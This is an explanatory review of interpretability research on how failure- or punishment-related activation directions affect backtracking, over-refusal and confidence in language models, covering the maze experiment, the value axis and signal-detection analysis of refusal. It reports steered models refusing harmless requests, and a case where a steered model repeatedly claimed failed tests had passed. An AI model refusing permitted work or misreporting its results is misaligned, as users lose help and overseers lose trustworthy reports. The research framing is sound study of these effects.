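# Negative internal states in reasoning models: their effects on backtracking, refusal and self-doubt

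## What backtracking, over-refusal and steering are

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. In most traces, the model sometimes writes "Wait" or "Actually" and goes back over earlier steps, which is called backtracking. Backtracking often corrects a wrong answer, but it can also continue long after the model has reached the right one.

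Researchers can read and alter the numbers inside a running model. Several teams have shifted those numbers toward patterns associated with failure, low expected success or unpleasant emotion. Some of the models then re-checked finished work, refused harmless requests or lost confidence in correct answers. In one experiment, a "punishment" pattern from a maze task increased both doubt and refusal. A negative state here means internal activity that researchers identify by its causes and effects, whether or not the model feels anything.

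### Useful and redundant backtracks

Take a small counting problem: how many whole numbers are there from 15 to 40, including both ends? An invented trace might run like this:

> 40 minus 15 is 25, so there are 25 numbers. Wait, that leaves out one of the ends. From 15 to 16 there are two numbers, and 16 minus 15 is only 1, so I have to add one. That makes 26. Wait, let me make sure. 15 to 19 is five numbers, 20 to 29 is ten, 30 to 39 is ten, and 40 is one more. 5 + 10 + 10 + 1 = 26. Yes, 26.

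The first "Wait" corrects a wrong answer, while the second adds a few lines and changes nothing. Without the answer key, a reader at that point in the trace couldn't tell which check would help, so one redundant check is not a serious fault. Over-checking is backtracking that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, and it can be detected only by counting the backtracks.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted the answers in three open models' reasoning traces on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Between 84 and 89 percent of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed that answer about five to nine times on average before they stopped. Some of those single answers were wrong, so the models sometimes re-checked an incorrect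 answer without correcting it.

Models without this training backtrack much less. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compares five small models trained to imitate R1 with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and spent a larger share of them on backtracking and on expressing uncertainty. Venhoff and colleagues counted backtracking only when a model abandoned its approach for another. The broader sense covers any point where the model doubts, revises or re-checks earlier work, including the second "Wait" above.

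### Directions and steering

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. These numbers are the model's activations, written h. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses a list of 4,096 numbers for each token.

To find a direction for doubt, researchers collect passages where the model expresses doubt and passages where it does not. They record h at one layer, average each group, and subtract:

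v = (average h with doubt) − (average h without doubt)

With two numbers in place of 4,096, suppose the doubtful passages average (2.0, 0.5) and the others (1.2, 0.9). The direction v is then (0.8, −0.4). Steering adds it back while the model runs, at a strength α that the experimenter chooses:

h′ = h + αv

At α = 2, an activation of (1.0, 1.0) becomes (2.6, 0.2). A negative α pushes the other way.

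The choice of the two groups strongly affects v. Venhoff and colleagues subtracted the average of their whole dataset from the average of the passages that showed a behaviour. Cheng and colleagues compared points where the model had rated its own confidence high with points where it had rated it low. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used matched pairs, each giving the same question two opposite answers. The subtraction keeps every difference between the groups, so if the doubtful passages also tend to come from harder problems, v will partly represent difficulty as well as doubt. Matching is the usual way to limit this.

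Steering strength also has to be chosen carefully. The typical size of h varies between layers and between models, so the same α can have a small effect in one model and a large effect in another. Raj therefore reports the length of αv as a fraction of the typical length of h. Cheng and colleagues found that large values of α produced degenerate text that usually ran to the length limit without an answer. Milder settings can also damage the model. Raj chose settings for four models that should have lowered scores by no more than one percentage point on any of three general ability tests, then tried them on fresh questions. Only 37.5 percent of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within that limit. With a three-point limit, the figure was 72.7 percent. This matters particularly for research on doubt, because a damaged model may also hedge, repeat itself and fail to answer.

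### What a steering effect proves

If adding v makes a model backtrack more, then v can cause backtracking. This result does not show whether the model relies on v when nobody is steering it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this point with refusal. Researchers can decode refusal from a layer if its activations predict refusals. If changing the activations changes the refusals, the intervention works under the conditions they tested. Neither result shows that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal. The paper calls a steering direction a "control handle". It may mix several concepts, and other handles may work equally well.

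*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used steering vectors much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the two models it tested. When the experimenters kept the task fixed and remapped its output labels, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them. The steering therefore looks more like a push toward certain outputs than a change in the task the models were carrying out. Cheng and colleagues similarly caution that although adding their confidence direction changes backtracking, the models may not naturally use that direction to the same extent.

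A direction is more likely to be part of how the model normally works if, in ordinary traces, it is already active before the behaviour appears and removing it makes the behaviour rarer.

The direction may also hardly matter, if any push of the same size would have a similar effect. Researchers test this by steering with random directions of equal length. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered five models toward using a software tool. On three of them, the effect was at least three times that of random directions. On Qwen3.5-27B it was no larger than random, so that result is little evidence about the direction. Random directions can also change a model's behavior. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), they made some of the larger Qwen models drift toward English.

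Comparing a steering vector only with random directions can be too easy a test. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the intended vector had an effect of 0.544 on a normalized scale in a Qwen model, against 0.175 for a random one. But three other meaningful directions, none of them built for the task, scored between 0.612 and 0.665. In a Llama model, the intended vector scored 0.824 and no comparison direction scored above 0.085. To show that failure or distress in particular causes doubt, an experiment needs to compare its vector with both random directions and other meaningful ones.

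### Over-refusal and the two error rates

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request or failing to answer it in substance. For example, a user who asks how to kill a frozen computer process should get instructions. A lecture on violence would be an over-refusal even without the words "I can't help", so *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts indirect refusals as well as direct ones.

A model can reach zero over-refusal by answering everything, so the over-refusal rate means little without the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Anthropic reports both for Claude Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), the model refused none of the harmless test requests and gave some harmful help on 5.33 percent of the harmful ones, under deliberately strict grading. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat site,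 harmful help fell to 0.47 percent and over-refusal rose to 0.34 percent.

Over-refusal rates can include refusals the model didn't write, because a provider's filter may block a request before the model replies. Steering could only change the model's own text. On one hard set of harmless questions, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes 17.4 percentage points of Claude Opus 5's refusal rate to such a filter and only 6.2 to the model's text. The rate also depends on the questions. Recent models wrote refusals to at most 2.8 percent of XSTest, an older set of safe questions that sound dangerous, but to between 15.2 and 45.2 percent of the newer FalseReject. A modest effect of internal states could easily go unseen on XSTest, where few questions are borderline.

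### Threshold shift or worse judgement

Suppose a negative state makes a model refuse more harmless requests. The model may now need less evidence of harm before it refuses, or it may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, long used in psychology, separates the two. It treats each request as giving off some amount of evidence of harm, and the model as refusing whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless requests refused. Then

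d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The quantity d′ measures judgement: how far apart the harmful and harmless requests lie, relative to their spread. The quantity c is the threshold. A lower c means a readier refusal.

Here is an invented model facing 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with two ways for a negative state to change it:

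| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Total errors | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84 | 16 | 32 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Lower threshold | 93 | 31 | 38 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Worse judgement | 69 | 31 | 62 | 1.0 | 0 |

Over-refusal nearly doubles to 31 in both cases, so an experiment with only harmless questions could not distinguish them. The model with the lower threshold answers 7 harmful requests, down from 16, and a cautious developer might accept that tradeoff. The model with worse judgement answers 31 harmful requests, which no developer would want.

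Real interventions are often closer to the middle row. *OPIUM* (2026) reports that adding a refusal direction to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced harmful compliance from 32.50 to 14.06 percent and full answers to harmless requests from 56.29 to 38.36 percent. If we crudely count anything short of a full answer as a refusal, c drops from about −0.15 to −0.69 while d′ rises only from 0.6 to 0.8, so most of the change is a threshold shift.

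Written instructions have a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that urged refusal and 0.55 with prompts that urged answering, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. Spelling out the rules, with a default for unclear cases, lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but barely changed d′ (2.36 and 2.41). The exact values are somewhat uncertain because a language model labelled the responses, and a human rater agreed with it on only 68.6 percent of a small sample.

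A threshold shift can still change accuracy, and whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how readily the model acted before the shift. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves that acted more readily. Accuracy rose on tests where a model had been too reluctant to act, and fell or stayed about the same where it had been too ready. So the same internal state could plausibly help one model and harm another.

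The same distinction applies to checking. A model with a low threshold readily re-checks both right and wrong answers, while a model with poor judgement re-checks wrong answers hardly more often than right ones. The value of a check then depends on how often it corrects a wrong answer and how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

The first question is whether negative states cause the extra backtracking and refusal in ordinary use as well as under steering. The second is whether the behaviour resembles the repeated checking of anxious people in more than its wording. The third is whether these states make a model more or less reliable. Answering that requires counting both the times a model doubts or refuses when it shouldn't and the times it fails to when it should, because a rise in doubt or refusal is consistent with either answer.

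## The maze experiment: a punishment vector that raises doubt and refusal

A vector for failure or distress usually comes from text about failure or distress, so if it makes a model hesitant, the text's gloomy vocabulary may be responsible. To avoid this problem, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, trained language models in a maze of office-supply emoji, rewarding some moves and punishing others. They built one vector from the rewarded moves and another from the punished ones, then added the vectors to models working on unrelated tasks. With the punishment vector, the models doubted their own reasoning, refused more requests and became less confident in their answers.

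### Reward without emotional associations

The maze was a response to a puzzle about training. A model that learns to write insecure code can begin to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. But insecure code already has bad associations in the text that models learn from. As Han points out in a summary of the paper, insecure code and bad behavior are linked by meaning and feeling, so the example reveals little about what reward does by itself.

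Han and colleagues therefore wanted a task in which neither the right choice nor the wrong one sounds good or bad. Each tile of their maze holds one of three emoji. The model gets a reward for landing on a ruler, a penalty for landing on a card index, and a very small penalty for landing on a receipt. They call these tiles Gold, Mold and Path, but the models never see the names.

The models also don't see the whole maze. In one prompt, reproduced in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) by the philosopher Iwan Williams, the model is at location (50, 49), is given the emoji to its north, east, south and west, and must reply with a single letter for its next move. A tile turns into Mold once the model has visited it, so going back is always a mistake. A model that has learned the rewards can use the neighbouring emoji to tell a good move from a bad one before making it.

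Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat moves that earned more reward. The main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, is small, with about four billion parameters. It follows instructions but isn't a reasoning model, so the experiment mainly shows what a negative state can add to a model that rarely doubts itself. A reasoning model that already re-checks most of its answers might respond more strongly, or hardly at all.

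### Two nearly opposite vectors

After training, the researchers recorded activations at the point where the model chose the last move of a trip. They averaged the trips that ended on Gold (g), on Mold (m) and on Path (p), and subtracted:

Gold vector = g − ½(m + p)

Mold vector = m − ½(g + p)

They also built the same two vectors from models that had never trained on the maze, to serve as controls.

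In the trained models, the Gold and Mold vectors point in nearly opposite directions. This may partly be because the models place reward and punishment at two ends of one scale, but some of the opposition comes from how the vectors are calculated. Without the Path trips, the Gold vector would be g − m and the Mold vector m − g, which are exact opposites whatever the model has learned. Including Path weakens this effect without removing it. If the three averages were equally far apart, the two vectors would still be 120 degrees apart.

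When a reader asked about this, Han pointed to a different subtraction that uses Path alone as the baseline. With that baseline, three equally distant averages would give vectors only 60 degrees apart, so the subtraction itself would tend to make the vectors similar, yet they still came out nearly opposite. The models do seem to put rewarded and punished moves on opposite sides of neutral ones, although Han describes the three averages as more of a triangle than a straight line.

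To get some idea of what the vectors represent, the researchers looked at which next words each one would make more likely. For the Mold vector, these were words for failure and impossibility. The researchers also compared the vectors with the model's representations of emotions. After maze training, pleasant emotions lay toward the Gold end and unpleasant ones toward the Mold end. The control vectors showed little of this pattern.

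The overlap with emotion is small, though. Williams gives a cosine similarity of 0.12 between the maze axis and the main pleasant-to-unpleasant dimension of emotion vectors, which are directions built from stories about particular emotions. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so 0.12 is probably not due to chance. But only 1.4 percent of the maze axis's squared length (0.12 squared) lies along the emotional dimension.

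Steering with the Mold vector adds both its emotional part and everything else in it, and any of this could make a model doubt. Steering with the emotional part and the remainder separately, at equal strength, would show which one causes the doubt.

### Four steering tests

Han and colleagues steered models in evaluations of sentiment, backtracking, confidence and refusal. In all four, adding the Mold vector had the opposite effect to adding the Gold vector, and subtracting either vector reversed its effect.

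In the sentiment test, models answered questions about their experiences and welfare, and about the maze emoji. Another language model rated how positive the answers sounded. The answers became more negative with the Mold vector and more positive with the Gold vector. The maze training itself does not seem to have made the model like rulers. Han considers the evidence on whether it likes the Gold emoji outside the maze a null result, but did not test this rigorously.

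The researchers tested backtracking on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. Adding the Mold vector produced what they call pathological backtracking. In one steered trace, the model rejects its result, says it will recalculate, and rejects the new result too. It then mentions a possible mistake, says it will do the problem properly, concludes that it has made a typo, and eventually writes "Wait — I don't know."

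In the steered passage, the model only doubts its previous remark and never returns to the numbers. Ordinary over-checking usually repeats some of the working, so it might find an error. A program that counts "Wait" and "Actually" would record a lot of backtracking in the steered passage, even though the model checks nothing there.

Accuracy is not one of the four outcomes, so the tests don't show whether the Mold vector makes a model less reliable. A model stuck in such a loop will probably not finish the problem. Weaker steering might still help by making a model recheck its work, especially if it rarely does so. Settling this would require counting how many wrong answers steering corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong, at a range of strengths.

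To measure confidence, the researchers had the model answer a factual question and then asked it whether its answer was correct, allowing only "True" or "False". They computed a score from the probabilities the model gave to the two words. The Mold vector lowered the score and the Gold vector raised it. Williams notes that other philosophers, Keeling and Street, have general doubts about measuring confidence this way.

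The vector might also make "False" more likely by favouring words for failure, even if the model's confidence in its answer hadn't changed. Asking the model whether its answer was *wrong* would help separate these explanations. A real loss of confidence should then make "True" more likely, while a preference for negative words should still favour "False".

In the refusal test, the Mold vector made models refuse more harmless requests, and the Gold vector made them comply more often. Refusals of harmless requests alone can't show whether the models' threshold for refusing shifted or they became worse at judging which requests are harmful. If the threshold shifted, a developer who used the Gold vector to reduce over-refusal would probably also get more compliance with harmful requests.

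All four results could arise without the model estimating success or failure. The Mold vector may only push the model toward words for failure and impossibility, which would be enough to produce gloomier answers, more interruptions mid-calculation, more "False" and more "I can't". *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* found a comparable push toward particular outputs in its own vectors.

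### Swapped emoji and models that never saw the maze

*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* calls the maze "(mostly) semantically neutral", but a ruler could conceivably have slightly more positive associations than a card index. Han and colleagues therefore swapped the two, rewarding the card index and punishing the ruler, and reproduced the effects. Han considers this the most important control because it shows that the effects depend on the reward rather than the picture.

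The effects held up when the experiment was repeated with models of other families and sizes and with another reinforcement learning algorithm. They also held up whether training changed all of a model's weights or only a small added set.

The effects also largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples and gives it no reward. This somewhat weakens the claim that reward itself is responsible. Learning which tiles to head for and which to avoid seems to be enough. The "punishment vector" may therefore represent a bad move of any kind, whether or not the model was ever punished for it.

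Han and colleagues then took the vectors from maze-trained models and added them to models that had not been trained on the maze. Sentiment, backtracking, confidence and refusal all shifted in the same directions as before, even though the untrained models' own activity along the axis did not distinguish Gold from Mold as they moved through the maze.

The authors conclude that the axis exists before maze training, and that learning the maze "recruits" it by attaching new outcomes to it. The effects also appear in models that have only learned to predict text, which suggests that the axis was not created by the other training an instruct model goes through before the maze. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the conference version of the paper, accordingly places the axis in the base model.

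A text predictor could plausibly learn such an axis from human writing. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training text includes writing by people who are crushed by failure, people who are energised by it and people who barely notice. A model can more easily predict what any of them will write next if it keeps track of how their plans are going. The paper also cites a follow-up by Abdullah and colleagues, who found that the axis accounted for a small but reliable share of what a model could put into words before maze training, and that the training increased this share.

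The design of the maze also supports the same conclusion. Williams points out that genuine backtracking is impossible there because a visited tile turns into Mold. The models can't have learned to backtrack from a task that always punishes it, so the connection between the Mold vector and "Wait" must come from earlier training.

These controls vary the maze and the model, but they don't compare the Mold vector with other meaningful vectors of the same length, such as vectors for sadness without failure or difficulty without failure. If a sadness vector produced equally long loops of self-doubt, the loops would be evidence about negative states in general. If it didn't, failure would be the better explanation.

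### More than confidence?

Han and colleagues call what they found a functional welfare axis, where functional welfare means a model's estimate of its own success or failure in reaching its goals. The word "functional" limits the claim to behaviour. Steering makes the model act as if things were going well or badly for it, but they do not claim that it experiences anything.

The axis may instead represent confidence. Low confidence in an answer would directly explain the lower "True" scores. It could also explain the backtracking, by leading the model to recheck its answer. It might explain the refusals too, if the model also has low confidence that it can respond well or safely.

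Han and colleagues reply with measurements taken without steering. On mathematics problems and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, activity was further toward Gold when the model's answer was correct and further toward Mold when it was wrong. A confidence axis would show the same pattern, because models tend to be more confident when they are right. Han and colleagues therefore sorted the answers into bins by confidence and compared right and wrong answers within each bin. If the axis measured only confidence, then among answers that a model considers about 80 percent likely to be correct, the right and wrong ones should have the same reading. Their readings differed, and the difference held across the bins. Han concludes that the axis, whatever it represents, tracks more than confidence.

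This rules out the simplest confidence interpretation, but the axis could still be measuring confidence. The "True" or "False" score is an imperfect measure of whatever internal confidence the model has, and the axis may be a second imperfect measure of it. If the two often disagree slightly, each will help predict correctness even when the other is held fixed. Similarly, when one of two imprecise thermometers in a room reads 20 degrees, the other still gives some information about the real temperature, even though both measure only temperature.

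On GSM8K, according to Williams, the researchers read the axis immediately after telling the model "That's right" or "That's wrong". A difference at that point could reflect the news of success or failure, whatever the model's earlier confidence. It could also be a response to the word "wrong", which would fit the negative-wording explanation. A difference between right and wrong answers before any feedback, at equal confidence, would be much stronger evidence that the axis tracks something beyond confidence.

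A cleaner test would separate confidence from success. A model can be certain that it has failed, for example when a user asks for a whole number whose square is 50 and the model proves that none exists. It should be highly confident in that answer even though it can't provide the number. A confidence axis should then point toward Gold, and a goal-success axis should point toward Mold, at least under some descriptions of the goal.

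### Tracking progress without feeling it

Williams considers whether the axis is a functional version of pleasure and displeasure, a claim Han and colleagues do not make outright. He grants that it meets the easier requirements: it has a positive and a negative end, comes in degrees, changes in activity as a conversation proceeds, and responds to success and failure without anyone asking the model how it feels. But a preference, or a belief about how a task is going, could have all of these properties.

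People often judge that a goal is within reach without feeling good about it. Williams gives the example of a cool-headed chess player who follows the state of the game closely without much pleasure or displeasure. Someone close to achieving a goal may even become more anxious. Pleasant smells and sudden pains need not involve a goal at all. Judging that things are going badly is therefore at most one possible trigger of an unpleasant state, and finding a representation of that judgement isn't the same as finding the state.

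An unpleasant state also motivates a creature to stop or avoid whatever caused it, and sometimes to change the state directly, as when a person takes a painkiller for a headache. Williams does not think backtracking and refusal map cleanly onto this pattern, though they might look like attempts to get away from a failing task. Neither Han and colleagues nor the other two teams he discusses tested whether a model would act to change its own internal state. To test this, an experimenter could give a steered model a tool that switches off the steering, describe the tool in unemotional terms, and see whether the model learns to use it more often under the Mold vector than under a control vector.

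Williams also asks whose success the axis represents. Anthropic's emotion vectors apply to story characters and users as well as to the model's own persona. The maze axis might likewise respond to somebody else's failure at a task. If it does, it represents failure in general, and "welfare" is a less suitable name. Reading about another person's errors might then make a model slightly more doubtful of its own work.

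One common test of negative mood in animals uses ambiguous cues. Researchers train an animal to approach one cue for a reward and stay away from another to avoid a punishment, then present a cue in between. Animals in a negative state more often treat it as a warning. Williams lists this judgement bias among the effects that nobody had looked for in the maze experiment or the two others he examines.

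The refusal test comes fairly close to it, because declining a borderline request resembles treating an ambiguous cue as a warning. For a proper comparison, the requests would have to range in small steps from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. The parallel would be quite good if the Mold vector increased refusals mostly in the middle of that range. If it increased refusals of plainly harmless requests just as much, the effect would look more like a general reluctance to act.

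A reader of Han's summary, who had co-written a paper on the arbitrariness of AI welfare measures, objected more bluntly that the sentiment and backtracking results show only that researchers can steer a model until it satisfies a chosen metric. This is some reason to question the word "welfare", especially for sentiment, since it is not very surprising that adding a negative vector produces negative answers. The objection is weaker against the findings on doubt and refusal, because these behaviors affect users whatever we call them.

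### A signal to persist or switch

Even if the axis isn't pleasure or displeasure, it might still help the model decide what to do. Han and colleagues compare the axis to the "common currency" of neuroeconomics, a single scale on which a brain is supposed to weigh different kinds of options, such as food and rest. Williams considers two ways the axis could serve this function and finds little evidence for either.

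The punishment vector could be a learning signal that records how well something went and adjusts later choices. Maze training doesn't need an internal record of reward, however, because the reward comes from outside the model and changes its weights directly. A model might still use such a record to adjust its behaviour within a single conversation, but Han and colleagues present no evidence that it does.

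Alternatively, the axis could guide choices as the model makes them. We would then expect a separate value for each option, such as north and east, and some comparison between them. Han and colleagues report neither. Williams contrasts this with a preference vector found by Gilg and colleagues. Steering with that vector changes which of two tasks a model chooses. But the effect appeared in Gemma-3-27B and not in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and removing the vector left natural choices essentially unchanged.

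Williams suggests a simpler possibility based on the backtracking. The model might face only two options, persisting with its current approach or switching to another, and the axis might represent their relative value. When the value of persisting fell below some threshold, the model would write "Wait" and try again. Williams says this hypothesis needs more evidence. It resembles the account in *The Value Axis* (2026), where a similar direction represents how likely the model's current strategy is to succeed.

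The persist-or-switch idea would explain the looping trace rather well. In ordinary use, a signal to switch should fade once the model has found a better approach. Steering with the Mold vector at every step keeps the signal high whatever the model does. Each new approach looks as bad as the last, so the model abandons it before doing any work. On this account, constant steering partly causes the loop, and a naturally occurring negative state might lead to one or two useful corrections and then subside.

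This explanation fits refusal less well. Declining a request could count as switching away from it, but a refusal often comes in the first few words, before the model has an approach to abandon. For the explanation to hold, the signal would have to reflect a prediction of how well the attempt will go. That is possible, since the maze vectors come from the moment just before an outcome, when the next tile is already visible.

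Steering for a short stretch of a trace and then stopping could test whether the punishment vector acts as a persist-or-switch signal or only pushes the model toward negative wording. If it acts as a signal, the model should change its approach and then carry on normally. If it only affects wording, the model should produce negative words while the steering lasts, without being especially likely to try a different method.

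Expected or recognised failure currently seems the simplest explanation for the doubt and refusal. It accounts for the maze outcomes, the words that the Mold vector makes more likely, the correctness results and the backtracking. Low confidence is hard to separate from expected failure, because a model that expects to fail on a question should also be unsure of its answer. The evidence for anything resembling an unpleasant feeling is weaker, mostly a small overlap with emotion vectors and some gloomy answers.

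Even a good measure of expected failure may not help much in predicting what a model will do. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that Han's definition makes low welfare too easy to attribute, because it requires only that a model represent itself as failing. Such a model may cheat, give up or become apprehensive, and the definition doesn't indicate which. They would define functional welfare to include the welfare-like behaviour that goes with a state, so the doubt and the refusals would be part of the state and not just effects of it.

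### Does the axis move without steering?

In their survey of the evidence, Jhaveri and colleagues classify the effects on confidence, backtracking and refusal as requiring steering. They also find that naturally occurring states are generally weaker than steered ones. An experimenter can choose a steering strength that no conversation would produce, so a dramatic loop under steering is weak evidence of how often users will encounter one.

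Jhaveri and colleagues found that ordinary conversation can shift a model's activity along the axis. They rebuilt the axis in Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google model, and gave the model either impossible puzzles or everyday requests. They rejected its answers seven times in a row on the puzzles and four times on the requests. Matched conversations had the same tasks and number of turns but no rejections. Rejection shifted the model's activity toward the negative end of the axis, most of all on the everyday requests. The size of the shift is hard to interpret because their check of the rebuilt axis confirmed only the direction of movement along it.

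Repeated rejection can therefore push a model in the same direction that Han and colleagues pushed theirs artificially. This does not establish that the natural push is large enough to cause extra doubt or refusal. Researchers would need to show that models re-check correct answers or decline harmless requests more often after rejection, and that holding activity along the axis at its normal level reduces the increase.

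## The value axis: whether a model judges it is on the right track

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov had to train models in a maze to get their punishment vector. In *The Value Axis* (2026), Nick Jiang, Isaac Kauvar and Jack Lindsey found a direction with similar effects on doubt by having a model read transcripts of a guessing game, without training it.

The researchers looked for a running estimate of "value", defined as the likelihood that a model's current strategy will achieve its goals. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a value function gives the expected reward from an agent's current position onward. The low end of this axis corresponds to expected failure, so low value is one kind of negative state. Most of the experiments use Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model with about eight billion parameters.

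### A guessing game with a hidden rule

In the game, a player receives paragraphs one at a time and must rewrite each to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or mentioning a musical instrument. Each attempt earns +1 or −1, and the player gets up to five attempts per paragraph. The criterion never changes, so a player who works it out can satisfy it on the first attempt from then on.

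Real games were too noisy, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 games in Qwen's style, using 50 criteria. In each game, the player pursues a plausible wrong guess until a randomly chosen paragraph, where it discovers the right criterion. After that, it states the criterion and meets it every time. Instead of playing, Qwen read these games with the player's turns presented as its own.

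The researchers computed the axis from the first paragraph after the discovery. In one example the criterion is a dash, and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The player has secured the point once it writes the dash. The researchers subtracted Qwen's average activations before the criterion is met from its average activations afterwards, then averaged the differences over all the games. No feedback arrives in the middle of a paragraph, so the difference can't be a reaction to reading "+1", as one of the maze measurements could have been.

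The axis could also partly represent how late a word appears in the paragraph, because the words after the dash always come later than the words before it. On 25 new criteria, the axis had an AUROC above 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random pair in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the new paragraphs had the same order, so a direction that tracked only word position would probably have passed too. Tasks that don't resemble the game provide better evidence.

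Among the words that the axis makes more likely, Jiang and colleagues point to Chinese phrases meaning "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points", which they read as encouragement. But the two highest-ranked phrases mean "other problems" and "omission", and the list also includes "again", "next time" and "won't again". These would suit someone who has just learned from a mistake, as the player in the game has. The axis may well partly reflect the game, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

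### What the axis tracks

Qwen answered 455 questions from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. The researchers then asked it 100 times per question whether it thought its answer was correct, and counted it as confident in an answer if more than half of its replies were "yes". Activity along the axis just before the reply separated the confident cases from the others with an AUROC above 0.75.

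They also supplied the reply themselves and measured the axis value at that reply. The value was higher on "yes" than on "no", and the order reversed when the question was whether the answer was *incorrect*. The maze experiment's "True" or "False" test lacked this reversal. In this yes-or-no test, the axis does seem to follow what Qwen believes about its answer, which is different from following whether the answer is right.

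For backtracking, the researchers generated 4,550 AIME traces and searched them for 13 phrases, including "Wait", "Hmm" and "I made a mistake". The 1,584 traces that contained at least one of these phrases had lower value on average, even when traces were compared at the same point. Harder questions could explain this, since they might both lower value and lead to more corrections. But value also drops sharply within a trace just before the model backtracks, which question difficulty explains less easily. This drop is one sign that the value direction is involved in the model's normal processing.

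The results on code are ambiguous. The researchers took correct solutions to 225 programming problems and altered each in four ways: they inserted a bug, broke the syntax, shuffled the lines or shortened every variable name to a single letter. Average value was higher for the original solutions in all four comparisons. The gap was largest for shuffled lines, with a Cohen's d of 1.05 (the difference between the averages, in standard deviations). It was 0.69 for single-letter names, which was larger than the gap for bugs or syntax errors.

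But consistently replacing a program's names with single letters only makes it harder to read, and the program still works. If the axis measured correctness, a bug should lower value more than an ugly name does. Qwen may miss many of the bugs, or the axis may respond partly to whether code looks good. Either way, high value is weak evidence that a program is correct.

### Steering toward doubt and persistence

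Steering toward low value made Qwen more likely to backtrack on AIME questions, and steering toward high value made it more likely to persist with its approach. The researchers also gave Qwen 400 unfinished traces and asked whether each would reach the right answer. High-value steering made Qwen answer "yes" more often, but less often when the question was reversed, so the steering doesn't merely make "yes" more likely. Value axes from several later layers had effects in the same directions.

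These tests measure how steering changes doubt, but not whether the doubt is useful. Jiang and colleagues counted a trace as backtracking if it contained at least one listed phrase, so a trace with one valuable correction counted the same as a trace with thirty empty ones. They don't report accuracy under steering, so it is unclear whether a model that persists under high-value steering is skipping a redundant check or ignoring a real error. When they compared layers, they left out traces that never reached an answer, which would remove endless loops like those the Mold vector produced in the maze experiment.

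On the programming problems, low-value steering produced longer solutions with rambling comments. High-value steering reduced the number of lines, comments and type hints, which are notes stating what kind of data a function handles. In one example, the program must determine whether a string can be turned into another by repeatedly sorting parts of it into ascending order. The low-value program opens with a long comment on its reasoning, the unsteered one has type hints but no comments, and the high-value one has neither.

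All three programs are wrong. Sorting "21" gives "12", yet each program would report that this is impossible. The long comment in the low-value version includes the mistaken claim that sorting can't change the relative order of characters. The researchers chose the example to illustrate style, so it can't show how often steering helps or harms. It does show that an over-explained answer isn't necessarily better checked, since the explanation doesn't include a test on "21", which would have exposed the error.

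Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did measure accuracy while steering a related state. In *Breaking Bad*, they built a "task badness" direction from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and subtracted it from the activations of Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model. When the subtracted vector was a quarter of the typical activation size, scores on four ability tests stayed within two percentage points of normal. At half the typical size, the GSM8K score fell by 5.8 points.

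The stronger push also often stopped the model from recognising failure. On a coding task with contradictory tests, in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed, sometimes immediately after reading the failure message. On a solvable version of the same task it succeeded in all 20 runs, because its belief that the tests had passed was correct. A developer who checked only solvable tasks would have missed the problem. Suppressing a negative state can therefore remove a model's awareness of its errors along with its needless doubt.

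### Two ways of going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the value axis in Qwen3.6-27B to test whether task badness is just its reverse. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.00, whereas opposites would be close to −1. The rebuilt axis also scored 0.46 at telling stories of tasks going well from stories of tasks going badly, slightly worse than guessing.

The rebuilt axis may have been poor. Its AUROC on its own held-out data was only 0.71, compared with more than 0.95 in the smaller Qwen, so the method may not transfer well to this model. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the mismatch could arise because the two directions were built differently.

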